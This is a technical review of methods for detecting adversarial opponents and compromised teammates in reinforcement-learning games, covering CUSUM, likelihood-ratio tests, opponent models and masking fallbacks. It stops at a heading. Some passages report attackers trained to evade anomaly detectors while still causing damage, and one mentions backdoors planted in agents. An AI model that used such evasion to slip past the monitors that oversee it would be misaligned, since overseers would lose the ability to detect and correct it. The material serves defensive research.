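Out-of-distribution detection means recognising situations unlike those in training. Most of the work on reinforcement learning agents concerns broken sensors, faulty motors and altered physics, so it bears only indirectly on adversarial opponents. Its detectors usually use observations and actions instead of activations. But it includes measurements of detection delay and false alarms, which Gleave and colleagues' analysis lacks.

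In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) tested eight detectors on an agent that lands a simulated spacecraft. They fitted the detectors to 30 normal runs and introduced nine kinds of anomaly a third of the way through new runs. No detector was best at everything. For four of the anomalies, the table gives the detector with the highest AUROC and the share of normal timesteps it would flag with a threshold low enough to catch 95% of abnormal ones. The delay is for the threshold the detector actually used, and could be at most 334 steps.

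| Anomaly | Best detector | AUROC | Normal timesteps flagged | Average delay in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy sensors | Time-series features | 0.999 | 0% | 0.1 |
| Stuck engine control | Kernel density | 0.919 | 51% | 45 |
| Exaggerated movement | Transition model | 0.927 | 17% | 297 |
| Delayed observations | Transition model | 0.697 | 85% | 323 |

Kernel density estimation places a small bump on every recorded data point. The time-series detector computes statistics such as averages and trends over a window of recent timesteps. The transition model predicts the next state from the current state and action, and its anomaly score is the prediction error.

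The high AUROC for the stuck engine is misleading, because catching 95% of the abnormal timesteps would mean flagging half of the normal ones. With exaggerated movement, the transition model separates normal from abnormal timesteps well but usually detects the change late. Its threshold was the highest score in the held-out normal data, and most runs were nearly over before any score exceeded it.

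Delayed observations are hard to detect because each one is a normal observation from a few steps earlier, so a density model that scores one observation at a time has no anomaly to detect. The same would be true of activations if an adversary could harm the victim through an unusual sequence of individually normal states.

Mittag and colleagues also found that several detectors' scores rise towards the end of a run even when nothing is wrong. One detector had an AUROC of 0.901 when they compared timesteps before and after the anomaly began, but only 0.539 when they compared abnormal and normal runs at the same timestep. Almost all of its apparent performance came from telling early timesteps from late ones. In Caulfield Curley and colleagues' robot games, adversarial games lasted 296 timesteps on average and normal ones 184, so researchers who don't compare games at the same timestep could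 mistake a long game for an attack.

### Signals that build up over time

Nasvytis and colleagues designed anomalies that are almost undetectable at any single timestep. They added random noise to an agent's observations from the start, then changed only how the noise at one step related to the noise at earlier steps, keeping its size constant. In their simplest test, where the agent observed only noise, a leading transition-model detector had an AUROC of about 0.5. Their own detector, DEXTER, computes statistics over the last ten timesteps and checks how easily those statistics can be isolated from normal data. Its AUROC was 0.89 and 0.83 on two versions of the test.

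To decide when to raise an alarm, they used the cumulative sum method, or CUSUM:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + A_t − Ā),

where A_t is the anomaly score at step t and Ā is its average in normal play. Scores above the average push the total up and scores below it bring the total back down, but never below zero. If the normal average is 1 and an attack raises the score to 1.5, the total grows by about 0.5 per step and passes a threshold of 10 after roughly 20 steps. In the noise-only test, DEXTER with CUSUM took 20 to 28 steps to raise an alarm. The transition model with CUSUM never raised one within the 200-step episodes.

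The advantage reversed for some sudden, severe faults. When a strong force acted on a simulated cart balancing a pole, the transition model raised an alarm after about one step, while DEXTER raised none before the episode ended. CUSUM also cannot make an uninformative score useful. In Mittag and colleagues' tests, a basic CUSUM detector had an average AUROC of 0.495, which is close to chance. For a game-playing agent, it would make sense to run a fast detector and a cumulative one together, with thresholds that keep their combined false-alarm rate acceptable.

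### Unusual is not the same as harmful

Even an accurate detector of unfamiliar situations can trigger a fallback at the wrong time. In tests by Nasvytis and colleagues, the lightest noise reduced reward by only about 1% for an agent trained with it, but the detector DEXTER still caught changes in that noise within about 25 steps in the pole-balancing task. If the fallback is a mask that does more damage than the noise, it would be better to ignore the change.

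Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, study robots that learn tasks by imitating demonstrations, and try to separate unusual situations from dangerous ones. Their system, FIPER, computes two scores. The first measures how unfamiliar the current observation is in the policy's internal representation. It uses a small network trained on data from successful runs to copy a fixed random network, which it does less accurately on unfamiliar inputs. The second measures how scattered the policy's actions are when many are sampled. FIPER predicts a failure only if both scores, added up over a short window, are above their thresholds.

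Römer and colleagues' method predicted failures earlier and more accurately than existing methods across five simulated and real environments. They set the thresholds from successful runs and let them vary during a run, which also handles scores that drift. The method caps the false-alarm rate only if new successful runs resemble the ones used for calibration, and the unfamiliar wrestlers in Sumo Humans would break that condition.

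*Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* (Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2024) studies agents with a backdoor, a hidden fault that an attacker plants in training and later activates with a trigger. The triggers used in the Atari game Breakout blend in with the observations the agent expects, so the paper looks for signs of the backdoor in the agent's activations instead.

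FIPER also requires the policy to be uncertain, which would reduce false alarms against opponents that are merely strange, such as the random one. But this requirement could cause it to miss the most dangerous attacks, which make the victim confidently wrong. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of a game against the adversary, often until one move before it lost the looped group.

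## Can an agent tell from the opponent's behaviour that something is wrong?

An agent can compare its opponent's actions with normal play without relying on its own evaluation of the position. An agent that forecasts its chance of winning could also treat a sudden fall in the forecast as an alarm, but this evidence is less independent because the forecast comes from the same network that the adversary exploits. The forecast may stay high until defeat is almost certain, as KataGo's did, and it also falls whenever the agent is losing to a better player.

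Comparing an opponent's actions with normal play requires an opponent model, which predicts the probability of each action the opponent might take next. The defender can train this model on games against normal opponents, so unlike a classifier trained on recorded attacks, it needs no examples of adversaries. The surprise of an action is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave that action. With natural logarithms, the surprise is 0.7 for an action with a predicted probability of 0.5 and 4.6 for one with a predicted probability of 0.01. Normal opponents sometimes take unlikely actions, so the detector has to add up evidence over many actions.

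Adding up the surprise of each move doesn't always reveal an abnormal opponent. If normal opponents play rock, paper and scissors a third of the time each, every move has a surprise of 1.1, so an opponent who plays only paper is no more surprising than a normal one. One remedy is to compare how well a model of normal play and a model of abnormal play predict the opponent's moves.

### The sequential likelihood-ratio test

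Let π_0(a | s) be the probability that a normal opponent takes action a in situation s, and π_1(a | s) the same probability for an abnormal opponent. The evidence from the action at step t is

ℓ_t = log [ π_1(a_t | s_t) / π_0(a_t | s_t) ],

which is positive if the action is more typical of the abnormal opponent. The detector keeps a running total, L_t = ℓ_1 + … + ℓ_t, and raises an alarm when the total reaches log b, where b is a number that the defender chooses. This is one half of a test that the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. Wald's version also stops if the total falls low enough to accept the normal explanation.

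Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Betting on Equilibrium*, apply the test to players in games and interpret it as a series of bets. A gambler starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it by π_1/π_0 after every action. Against a normal opponent, the average multiplier is

Σ_a π_0(a | s) · π_1(a | s) / π_0(a | s) = Σ_a π_1(a | s) = 1,

so the gambler breaks even on average. A gambler in a fair game seldom gets rich, and the probability that the stake ever reaches b is at most 1/b. With b = 100, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 1%, however long the game lasts.

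Against the abnormal opponent, the average evidence per step is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies:

D = Σ_a π_1(a | s) · log [ π_1(a | s) / π_0(a | s) ].

It is positive whenever the policies differ. When the alarm sounds, the total is log b plus an overshoot no larger than C, the most evidence that a single action can carry. If D is the same at every step, the average total at the alarm also equals D times the average number of steps. The expected detection delay E[τ] therefore satisfies

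log b / D ≤ E[τ] ≤ (log b + C) / D.

In games where D depends on the situation, Gauthier and colleagues prove the upper bound with D averaged over the situations that arise in abnormal play.

Suppose normal opponents in rock-paper-scissors pick each move a third of the time, while an abnormal opponent plays paper half the time and rock and scissors a quarter of the time each. Each paper adds log 1.5 = 0.405 to the total, and each rock or scissors subtracts 0.288. Against the abnormal opponent, the average evidence per round is 0.5 × 0.405 − 0.5 × 0.288 = 0.059. With b = 100 the threshold is 4.6, so the alarm comes after 78 to 85 rounds on average.

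The table repeats the calculation for other opponents that favour paper, each time assuming the detector has the right π_1. The last column gives the average loss by then for the player from the first section, who plays rock half the time.

| How often the opponent plays paper | Evidence per round | Average rounds before the alarm | Points lost by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 1.10 | 5 | 1.25 |
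| 50% | 0.059 | 78–85 | about 5 |
| 40% | 0.0097 | 474–493 | about 12 |

An opponent with a smaller bias wins more in total before the agent detects it. Halving the bias halves the agent's loss per round but makes detection take about four times as long, so the total loss roughly doubles. Gauthier and colleagues found the same relationship in a soccer game on a small grid, where a player mixed an equilibrium policy with a more timid one. Detection time rose with the inverse square of the timid policy's share.

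The running total works less well if the opponent starts normally and changes later. In the half-paper example, normal play lowers the total by about 0.057 a round. After 1,000 normal rounds, it would take about 960 rounds of abnormal play to bring the total back to zero. The CUSUM method from the previous section avoids this because its total never falls below zero. In this version, each step adds ℓ_t to the total without subtracting an average.

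Returning to zero weakens the guarantee against false alarms, because each return starts a new test with its own chance of a false alarm, up to 1/b. In an endless game, a false alarm is certain to happen eventually, though the average wait for one is at least b rounds. Raising b from 100 to 10,000 makes this guaranteed wait 100 times as long but only about doubles the detection delay, because the delay depends on log b.

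Defenders rarely know exactly how an abnormal opponent will play. Gauthier and colleagues therefore bet on many candidate policies and average the stakes, which keeps the limit on false alarms because an average of fair bets is still fair. With m equally weighted candidates, the average is at least 1/m of the most successful stake, so the detector needs at most log m of extra evidence. If the defender doesn't know which move the half-paper opponent favours, the detector could use three candidates, which would add about 19 rounds.

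Specifying π_0 is the harder problem. The limit on false alarms holds only if the opponent plays exactly π_0, which Gauthier and colleagues assume the monitor knows. But normal opponents differ from one another, and one whose style is closer to π_1 will eventually trigger the alarm.

Gauthier and colleagues also describe a test for repeated matrix games that needs no opponent model. It tracks how much each player would have gained from a different action, because at equilibrium no player gains on average by switching. With payoffs between 0 and 1 and an average missed gain of about 0.033 a round, the test took 1,765 rounds on average to raise an alarm. Even a faster test of this kind would be little use in the robot games, because self-play had not brought the normal policies to equilibrium, so the test would raise alarms in normal games too.

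### Which known opponent is this?

*Bayesian Policy Reuse* (2015) deals with an agent that has a library of ready-made policies and too little time to learn a new one. Applied to opponents, the method keeps a belief β(k) for each known type k, and updates it by Bayes' rule after each new signal x_t:

β_t(k) = β_{t−1}(k) · P(x_t | k) / Σ_j β_{t−1}(j) · P(x_t | j).

The agent updates its beliefs about the opponent's type using a signal, such as the opponent's action or the reward from a whole game. It then picks a policy from the library that should do well given these beliefs. If one of the types is an adversary that the agent has already met, a high belief in that type can serve as an alarm.

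The agent's beliefs about the opponent's type always add up to 1, even if the opponent matches none of the types. *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried, 2025) gives an example in rock-paper-scissors. The opponent plays each move a third of the time, but the agent's three types play rock, paper and scissors with probabilities (0.2, 0.4, 0.4), (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.3, 0.5). The agent's belief in the first type approaches certainty over time because that type is the closest of the three to the opponent's actual play. If the agent starts with equal beliefs and each move comes up 100 times in 300 rounds, its belief in that type reaches 99.8%. The best reply to that type is to play scissors every time, which would lose every round to an opponent that then switched to rock.

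Li, Handina and colleagues (2024) calculate how much a player can lose by acting on a wrong belief about its opponent in *Safe Exploitative Play with Untrusted Type Beliefs*. One of their examples is matching pennies, where one player wins 1 point if two coins match and loses 1 if they don't. This player gives a weight of λ to the best reply to its belief and 1 − λ to equilibrium play. Its payoff then falls short of the best possible by at most 1 − λ if the belief is right, but by as much as 1 + λ if it is wrong. No strategy has a better combination of these two limits, so a player that wants to guarantee the best possible payoff when its belief is right has to risk a shortfall of 2 when it is wrong.

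### Has the opponent switched policy?

*Adaptive Opponent Policy Detection in Multi-Agent MDPs* (Mridul, Khan and colleagues, 2024) describes a method for handling opponents that may switch between known policies mid-game without warning. The agent stores a bank of possible opponent policies and a response trained against each. It assumes that the opponent is following one of these policies and measures the error of each observed action as 1 − p, where p is the action's probability under the assumed policy.

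The agent adds up these errors, with a decay that stops the total from growing forever when the opponent follows the assumed policy. In that case, the expected error in a given situation is Σ_a p(a)(1 − p(a)). If the opponent doesn't follow the policy, Mridul and colleagues assume that all n actions are equally likely, which gives an expected error of (n − 1)/n. When the total passes a threshold, the agent switches to its response to the opponent policy that now seems most probable. In a predator-prey game with sudden switches, this method outperformed agents trained with PPO alone.

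The assumption about switched opponents describes adversaries poorly. Suppose the assumed policy gives three actions probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The expected error is 0.34 for an opponent that follows the policy and 0.67 for one that acts at random. An adversary that always takes the first action has an error of only 0.2, so it appears to follow the policy more closely than an opponent that really does. If the assumed policy gives all three actions the same probability, the error is 0.67 whatever the opponent does, so the method, like plain surprise, cannot show whether the opponent is following the policy.

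### Does any model fit?

A new adversary may match nothing in the agent's records. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2019), in *Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?*, developed a test that can reject a model of the opponent without needing an alternative model. They suggest that an agent could respond to repeated rejections by switching to a fallback policy such as a maximin strategy, which maximises its worst-case payoff.

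For every action the opponent takes, the agent samples an action from its model of the opponent, given the same history. It then scores both sequences of actions. If the model is right, the scores should differ only by chance. To learn how large chance differences are, the agent samples more sequences from the model, usually 50. It rejects the model when the observed difference would be very unlikely by chance.

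The test can combine several scores. One compares the predicted probability of each action the opponent takes with that of the most likely action. Another compares how often the opponent has used each action with how often the model predicted it, so it would catch the opponent who always plays paper. In the main experiment, this frequency score did badly on its own because the players' action probabilities changed at random from step to step, so all of them used every action about equally often in the long run. Combinations of scores were much more reliable. In games of 10,000 steps with up to 20 actions, the test was often right at nearly every step, whether the model was correct or wrong.

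Albrecht and Ramamoorthy then tried opponents that adapt to the agent's choices, in 78 two-action matrix games. The test still handled correct models well, but its results for wrong models were mixed. An adaptive opponent's policy may contain reactions that the agent's play never provokes, and the test cannot find errors in how the model predicts those reactions. Accuracy improved when the agent acted at random, which provoked more of them. This limitation may matter less for detecting adversaries, because any behaviour that harms the victim must occur in games the victim plays.

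Repeated testing is a bigger concern. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy measured the share of timesteps at which the test was right. Neither that measure nor a false-alarm rate per timestep puts a useful limit on false alarms over a whole game. Gauthier and colleagues compare repeating a fixed-sample test as data accumulate to p-hacking, where a researcher keeps running tests until one gives a significant result. Their betting approach avoids the problem, but it needs an alternative hypothesis to bet on.

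### Compromised teammates

The most thorough experiments on behavioural alarms come from cooperative games in which an attacker takes control of one member of a team. Kazari, Shereen and Dán (2023), in *Decentralized Anomaly Detection in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, gave each agent a recurrent neural network that predicts a teammate's next action from the agent's own observations. The score for each action is

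log [ p(a_t) / max_a p(a) ],

which is 0 for the most likely action and negative for all others. An agent raises an alarm if a teammate's average score falls below a threshold.

The attacker learned to choose the actions that most reduced the team's reward. Across two StarCraft battles, a predator-prey game and a food-gathering game, the detector's AUROC against this attack was between 0.979 and 1. In the larger StarCraft battle, which could last 150 steps, it detected the attack in fewer than 10 steps on average, with almost no false alarms. Detection took up a larger share of the predator-prey game, which had a 25-step limit. The predictors gave all five actions almost equal probability at the start, so the first few moves were little evidence either way.

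Kazari and colleagues also trained attackers that had access to the detector's predictions to keep their scores normal. These attackers generally had to do less harm to avoid detection. The exception was the food-gathering game, where one attacker did as much harm as the original but was caught only about 20% of the time. Kazari and colleagues suggest that the teammates' observations may have had too little in common for them to predict one another. The task may also have needed such precise cooperation that a small change in one agent's behaviour could ruin it.

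A later paper, *Distributed Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kazari, Shereen and Dán, 2025), extends the method to continuous actions, such as the forces that a robot applies to its joints. The detector predicts a bell-shaped distribution over actions and scores how far the actual action lies from its centre, relative to the expected spread. If the predicted distribution is right, an agent with d action dimensions has an average score of −d/2 in every situation. Two CUSUM totals detect scores that are persistently too low or too high, so an agent that stays suspiciously close to the most likely action would also trigger an alarm.

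The table compares an attacker that ignored the detector with the more cautious of two attackers trained to evade it. The last column gives the damage to the team's reward as a share of the damage from the first attacker.

| Game | AUROC, attacker ignores detector | AUROC, attacker evades detector | Damage by evasive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiwalker (robots carry a package) | 0.996 | 0.954 | 81% |
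| Tag (predators chase prey) | 0.993 | 0.968 | 88% |
| World Comm (a larger chase with hiding places) | 0.995 | 0.912 | 69% |
| Pistonball (pistons move a ball) | 0.999 | 0.876 | 61% |

The evasive attackers still did most of the damage but remained fairly easy to detect. Kazari and colleagues' results do not quite support their conclusion that only attacks with very limited impact can go partly undetected. In Multiwalker, an attack that made small changes to the compromised agent's actions was detected with an AUROC of only 0.674, yet it did about a third as much damage as the strongest attack. In Tag, random actions did 91% as much damage as the strongest attack and were detected with an AUROC of 0.843.

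The same experiments somewhat support watching actions instead of looking for unusual observations. When each agent checked only its own observations for anomalies, the AUROC against the strongest attack was 0.61 in Multiwalker and 0.55 in Tag, while the detector that tracked actions scored more than 0.99.

*Quickest Detection of Adversarial Attacks Against Correlated Equilibria* (Kazari, Kanellopoulos and Dán, 2025) studies an attacker that tampers with a public signal players use to coordinate. It models the attacker's trade-off between damage and concealment as a zero-sum game with the defender. It proves that a generalized CUSUM test is asymptotically optimal against attackers that make the best possible trade-off. In a simulated traffic network, the test limited the losses.

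### From teammates to opponents

A team's designers know how each member should act, so any departure from that policy is a fault. But an opponent can play however it likes, so the detector has to accept many styles as normal. As with the density models of activations, this also lets more abnormal play pass as normal. Each action therefore gives less evidence, and detection takes longer.

The agent may also have less to observe. In the MuJoCo games, the victim sees its opponent's joint positions but not the commands that move the joints, so a detector would have to predict movements instead of actions. In poker, as Ganzfried points out, a player who folds doesn't reveal any cards, so the agent can't tell whether the fold was a strange choice. In Kazari and colleagues' experiments, any one of several teammates could raise the alarm, whereas in a two-player game the victim is the only observer.

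A model of normal opponents may also be least informative about an opponent that aims to interfere with the agent. In *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?*, Petran and Edelkamp (2027) trained an agent to predict where its rival was heading in a food-gathering game with limited vision. The predictions helped against an unfamiliar rival that was also looking for food, but the advantage disappeared against one that could see the whole map and simply followed the agent. The experiment measured how much food was collected and did not test detection. A detector might even benefit from failed predictions if it recorded them as surprise.

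An adversary that copied a normal opponent's action probabilities in every situation would leave no evidence, but it would also win no more often than that opponent. To win more, it has to behave differently, and the risk depends on how much it can gain from a difference too small to detect in time. In the food-gathering team, a small difference was enough to do the full damage. A victim that collapses when it sees its opponent in one particular body position may be just as vulnerable, because the opponent needs to behave abnormally only for a moment.

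## How well does detecting and then masking work?

Gleave and colleagues suggested using their density model to trigger a conservative fallback policy. In 2023, Caulfield Curley and colleagues at the University of Galway built a system like this, in which a trained classifier replaces the density model and the mask is the fallback policy.

The researchers used three kickers as victims in the game Kick and Defend. Each kicker played 500 games against each of three adversarial goalkeepers trained by Gleave and colleagues and three normal ones trained by Bansal and colleagues, for a total of 4,500 games against each kind of goalkeeper. At every timestep, the researchers recorded the kicker's 384 observation values and its network's 128 activations.

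### From single timesteps to whole games

The four simplest classifiers used the activations from one timestep at a time. The best, a random forest (which combines the votes of many decision trees), labelled 71.1% of the test timesteps correctly. It got 99.9% right on its training data, so it had largely memorised them. Logistic regression and nearest-neighbour matching scored between 64% and 65%, and naive Bayes scored 57%.

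These scores are worse than they look because adversarial games lasted longer and supplied about 62% of all timesteps. Unless Caulfield Curley and colleagues balanced the two classes, which they don't mention doing, a classifier that labelled every timestep "adversarial" would have been right about 62% of the time. The imbalance might also explain why the random forest so often misclassified normal goalkeepers as adversarial.

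They then trained a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which processes a sequence one step at a time and keeps a memory of earlier steps. For each full game, it output one number, close to 0 for an adversary and close to 1 for a normal goalkeeper. After ten passes through the training data with default settings, it correctly classified 98.0% of the test games from activations and 98.4% from observations. The network can combine weak evidence from many timesteps, and it may also have used the length of the game.

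### The live rule

A kicker needs the answer while the game is still going on. At each timestep t, the LSTM reads everything so far and outputs a prediction p_t. The detector averages the last 35 predictions:

m_t = (p_{t−34} + … + p_t) / 35.

In the first test with activations, the detector raised an alarm when m_t fell below 0.05 and classified the goalkeeper as normal when m_t rose above 0.8. Either decision was final. If m_t never crossed either threshold, the detector made no decision. In the full system, an alarm switches the mask on for the rest of the game.

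Averaging stops one odd prediction from triggering the mask, but it adds a delay. If the predictions dropped from 0.5 to 0.01 in a single step, the average would take 33 timesteps to fall below 0.05.

The upper threshold does little for the defence, because the kicker plays the same way whether the detector has declared the goalkeeper normal or is still undecided. The only difference is that the detector stops checking once it declares a goalkeeper normal. Caulfield Curley and colleagues compared several upper thresholds on 250 recorded games. A threshold of 0.7 gave seven wrong decisions and 0.8 gave one, so at least six of the seven were adversaries that the detector had declared normal too soon. Removing the upper threshold would prevent such errors, but it would also give the detector more time to raise false alarms about normal goalkeepers.

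After the tests on recorded games, the kicker played another 4,500 games against each kind of goalkeeper with the detector built in. For these games, the thresholds were changed to 0.05 and 0.9 for activations and to 0.15 and 0.95 for observations.

| Test | Adversaries detected | Adversaries declared normal | Adversaries undecided | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded games, activations | 98.4% | 0% | 1.6% | 0.8% |
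| Recorded games, observations | 96.9% | 0% | 3.1% | 0% |
| Live play, activations | 92.4% | 4.8% | 2.8% | 2.6% |
| Live play, observations | 90.4% | 0% | 9.6% | 0% |

The live figures are the better guide to how the defence would perform. For activations, the researchers chose the upper threshold using the same 250 recorded games on which they reported the results, so the top row probably overstates the detector's performance. The live test is also much larger. When the detector used observations, it raised no false alarms in 4,500 games, so its true false-alarm rate against these three normal goalkeepers is probably below 0.07%.

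Some games are too short for the detector to reach a decision. When it used activations, it had not decided by the end of five of the 250 recorded games. Three of those five lasted under 40 timesteps, barely longer than the averaging window.

Detection times are available only for the recorded games. In adversarial games, the detector raised the alarm on average 36% of the way through when it used activations and 30% of the way through when it used observations. These points are roughly 90 to 105 timesteps into a game of average length. The detector took 64% of the game to recognise a normal goalkeeper from activations, but this delay does no harm because the kicker already plays normally.

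Caulfield Curley and colleagues conclude that the adversary has no single "killer blow" and that the detector can recognise it long before it succeeds. The improved win rates support this for many games, but an average doesn't show how often the adversary had already won by the time the detector raised the alarm.

### Random goalkeepers and what the classifier uses

The researchers also retrained both classifiers with games against a goalkeeper that moved at random. The classifiers still separated normal goalkeepers from the other two kinds, but they often confused random with adversarial play, especially when they used activations.

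Caulfield Curley and colleagues think this confusion is harmless, because random opponents are unlikely in practice and a masked kicker would probably beat one. They did not test the second claim. *Adversarial Agents in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, the reimplementation with the cruder mask, found that permanent masking cut the three kickers' win rates against a random goalkeeper from 62.0% to 40.7%, from 45.3% to 12.9%, and from 68.4% to 18.2%.

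To find out what the classifier relied on, Caulfield Curley and colleagues shuffled the values of one observation at a time and measured the change in accuracy. No single observation mattered much, with the largest drop being about 1 percentage point. Knee and abdomen rotations and one shoulder rotation were among the most important. The researchers therefore suggest that abnormal shoulder movement is one of the main things that disrupt the kicker. But the test only identifies movements that help tell the goalkeepers apart, which may not be the ones that disrupt the kicker.

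Most of the 384 observations probably don't describe the goalkeeper, since a humanoid adversary controls only 24 of the victim's inputs. As with activations, the classifier may partly respond to the kicker's own movements. A test that used only the goalkeeper's joint positions would show how much this matters.

### What the mask gained

Masking after an alarm raised the kickers' average win rate against adversarial goalkeepers from 55.3% to 72.1% when the detector used observations and to 72.5% when it used activations. The difference between the last two averages could easily be due to chance. *Know Your Enemy*, a shorter account of the same study, also reports these averages. Across the nine pairings, the lowest win rate rose from 24.8% to 58.8% with observations and 63.2% with activations, and the highest rose from 65.2% to 81.4% and 84.8%, respectively.

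The mask only affects games in which the detector raises an alarm, so the whole gain comes from those games. Dividing the gain by the live detection rate gives about 18.6 percentage points per detected game for both versions. If the missed games would have benefited equally, a detector that caught every adversary with the same delay would have raised the average to about 74%, less than 2 points above the actual system. Any large improvement would therefore have to come from an earlier alarm or a better fallback policy.

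Caulfield Curley and colleagues did not include a kicker masked from the start, so their results don't establish how much the delay in masking hurts the kicker. Permanent masking generally helped in Gleave and colleagues' experiments, but in the reimplementation it left two of the three kickers with almost no wins against their own adversaries.

The Galway kickers did far better than that, although their mask also seems to have held the goalkeeper's stored position constant. Masking may have hurt their performance less because they had full sight during the first part of the game. The two set-ups may also differ in other ways, since their results differ even without masking.

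In Gleave and colleagues' slides, the kicker won at most 7% of games against the adversarial goalkeeper. The Galway kickers faced adversaries from the same source and won 55.3% of games before any masking. Two-thirds of the Galway pairings used mismatched adversaries, but that can't explain the whole difference. No pairing had a win rate above 65.2%, so the kickers must have won at least 35.5% of games on average against their own adversaries.

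An average of 55.3% is about what Gleave and colleagues' results would suggest against a goalkeeper that lay limp or moved at random, since those two opponents won 30% to 50% of games. The attack therefore seems to have been much weaker in the Galway set-up, for reasons the paper doesn't explain. Against a full-strength attack, there would be more lost games for masking to recover, but the adversary might also end more of them before the alarm.

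### Recognising known attackers

The classifiers were tested on new games, but these games had the same three adversaries and three normal goalkeepers as the training games. A classifier could do well by learning how each of these six moves, without learning anything that adversaries have in common. The 90% to 92% detection rate therefore applies to known attackers, and the rate for a new one could be much lower.

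The recorded games would have allowed a harder test, in which the classifier is trained on two adversaries and tested on the third. Even that test would be fairly easy, because all three adversaries were trained with the same method. A classifier whose only examples of adversaries were goalkeepers writhing on the ground might well label an adversary like Zheng and colleagues' intercepting blocker as normal.

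False alarms may also be more common in deployment, because the detector had already learned what these three normal goalkeepers look like and a deployed agent would meet others. A competent goalkeeper with a new style might look abnormal, as the unfamiliar wrestlers in Sumo Humans did.

Caulfield Curley and colleagues also did not report how often the kickers with the detector beat normal goalkeepers. The kickers' win rate against the three known normal goalkeepers can't have fallen much. When the detector used observations, it raised no false alarms, so the mask never came on and the win rate could not change. When it used activations, it raised a false alarm in 2.6% of normal games, so the win rate can have fallen by at most 2.6 percentage points. For unfamiliar goalkeepers, both the false-alarm rate and the effect of each false alarm on the win rate are unknown.

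The study appears as a workshop paper and two short conference abstracts, both called *Know Your Enemy*, which give the same main results. No later work seems to have repeated the experiment, tried it in another game or tested the detector on unseen adversaries. Caulfield Curley and colleagues themselves propose a harder test, in which adversaries lose reward whenever the classifier recognises them.

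### When is the mask worth its cost?

Whether a defence improves the agent's overall win rate depends on how often the agent meets an adversary. You Shall Not Pass is the best game for calculating this, because Gleave and colleagues give clear win rates for all four combinations of victim and opponent. If there are no ties, so that the runner wins every game the blocker doesn't, masking raises the runner's win rate against the adversary from 14% to 99%, a gain of 85 percentage points, and lowers it against the normal blocker from 53% to 22%, a loss of 31 points.

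Let q be the share of opponents that are adversarial. A permanent mask improves the runner's overall win rate if

85q > 31(1 − q),

which means that q must be greater than 31/116, or about 27%. Few agents are likely to meet that many adversaries, so Gleave's objection to blinding the victim permanently is a good one.

A detector limits both the gain and the loss to the games in which it raises an alarm. Let d be the share of adversaries it detects and f the share of normal opponents that set off a false alarm. If the alarm comes at the very start of the game, the defence pays when

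85dq > 31f(1 − q).

With a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 2%, the break-even share of adversaries is about 0.8%. The table gives the runner's overall win rate at different shares of adversaries.

| Share of adversaries | Never masked | Always masked | Masked after an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 53.0% | 22.1% | 52.4% |
| 1% | 52.6% | 22.8% | 52.8% |
| 10% | 49.1% | 29.7% | 56.2% |
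| 50% | 33.5% | 60.5% | 71.4% |
| 90% | 17.9% | 91.3% | 86.7% |

When adversaries are very rare, the runner does about half a percentage point worse with the detector than without it. A permanent mask does better than the detector once adversaries make up more than about 78% of opponents, because the detector misses one adversary in ten.

A detector can be useful even if most of its alarms are false. If 1% of opponents are adversarial, then in 10,000 games the runner meets 100 adversaries and 9,900 normal blockers. The detector raises 90 correct alarms and 198 false ones, so 69% of its alarms are false. Masking still helps on balance, because it gains 85 points after a correct alarm and loses 31 after a false one.

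After an alarm, the runner should put the mask on if the probability that its opponent is an adversary is above 27%, the same threshold as before. If 1% of the population are adversaries, an alarm raises that probability to 31%, which is just above the threshold.

In You Shall Not Pass, a missed adversary does nearly three times as much harm as a false alarm. Caulfield Curley and colleagues nevertheless treat false alarms as the more serious error, arguing that an unmasked kicker will probably lose to an adversary anyway. This reasoning is wrong because the mask might have prevented that loss. But with equal error rates, false alarms do more total harm whenever fewer than 27% of opponents are adversarial, so avoiding them may still be the right priority.

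### The effect of delay

An instant alarm is unrealistic. The Galway detector needed around 100 timesteps, and a runner that has already fallen gains nothing from a mask. Let s be the share of detected games that the mask can still save. The average gain in a detected game is then 85s points, and the condition becomes

85sdq > 31f(1 − q).

If 1% of the runners still standing fell at each timestep of an attack, 37% of games could still be saved after a delay of 100 timesteps, and the break-even share of adversaries would rise from 0.8% to 2.2%. The next table shows the effect for other values of s, with the detection rate held at 90%.

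| Detected games the mask can still save | Break-even share with 2% false alarms | Break-even share with 10% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.8% | 3.9% |
| 50% | 1.6% | 7.5% |
| 20% | 3.9% | 17% |
| 10% | 7.5% | 29% |

Halving the share of games that the mask can save has about the same effect as doubling the false-alarm rate. A defender who reduces false alarms by making the detector wait for more evidence can therefore end up no better off. The table somewhat overstates the harm from a slow detector because it subtracts the full 31 points for every false alarm. A late false alarm would probably do less harm, since the runner would already have covered part of the course with full sight.

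These calculations use win rates from You Shall Not Pass, but the detection and false-alarm rates are round numbers close to those from live play in Kick and Defend. A detector for You Shall Not Pass might differ in speed and accuracy.

The Galway results alone allow a rougher estimate for Kick and Defend. With activations, the defence gained 17.2 percentage points against adversaries and lost at most 2.6 points against normal goalkeepers. It therefore improves results overall if more than about 13% of goalkeepers are adversarial. The true threshold is probably well below that, because 13% assumes that every false alarm turned a certain win into a loss. With observations, the defence had no false alarms, so it would improve results however rare adversaries were.

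Both estimates apply only to goalkeepers that the classifier was trained on. Unfamiliar normal opponents could change the break-even share a great deal. If 30% of unfamiliar normal blockers set off the alarm in You Shall Not Pass, the break-even share with an instant alarm would rise from 0.8% to 11%.

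## What should the agent fall back to?

A mask takes little work to set up as a fallback because it reuses the victim's network, but it made the runner 31 percentage points worse against normal blockers. The defender could instead use an equilibrium policy, a policy trained separately to be robust, the best of a fixed set of policies, or a filter that overrides only dangerous actions. These options differ in what the defender must prepare before the game and in how much a false alarm hurts its play.

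### What each fallback requires

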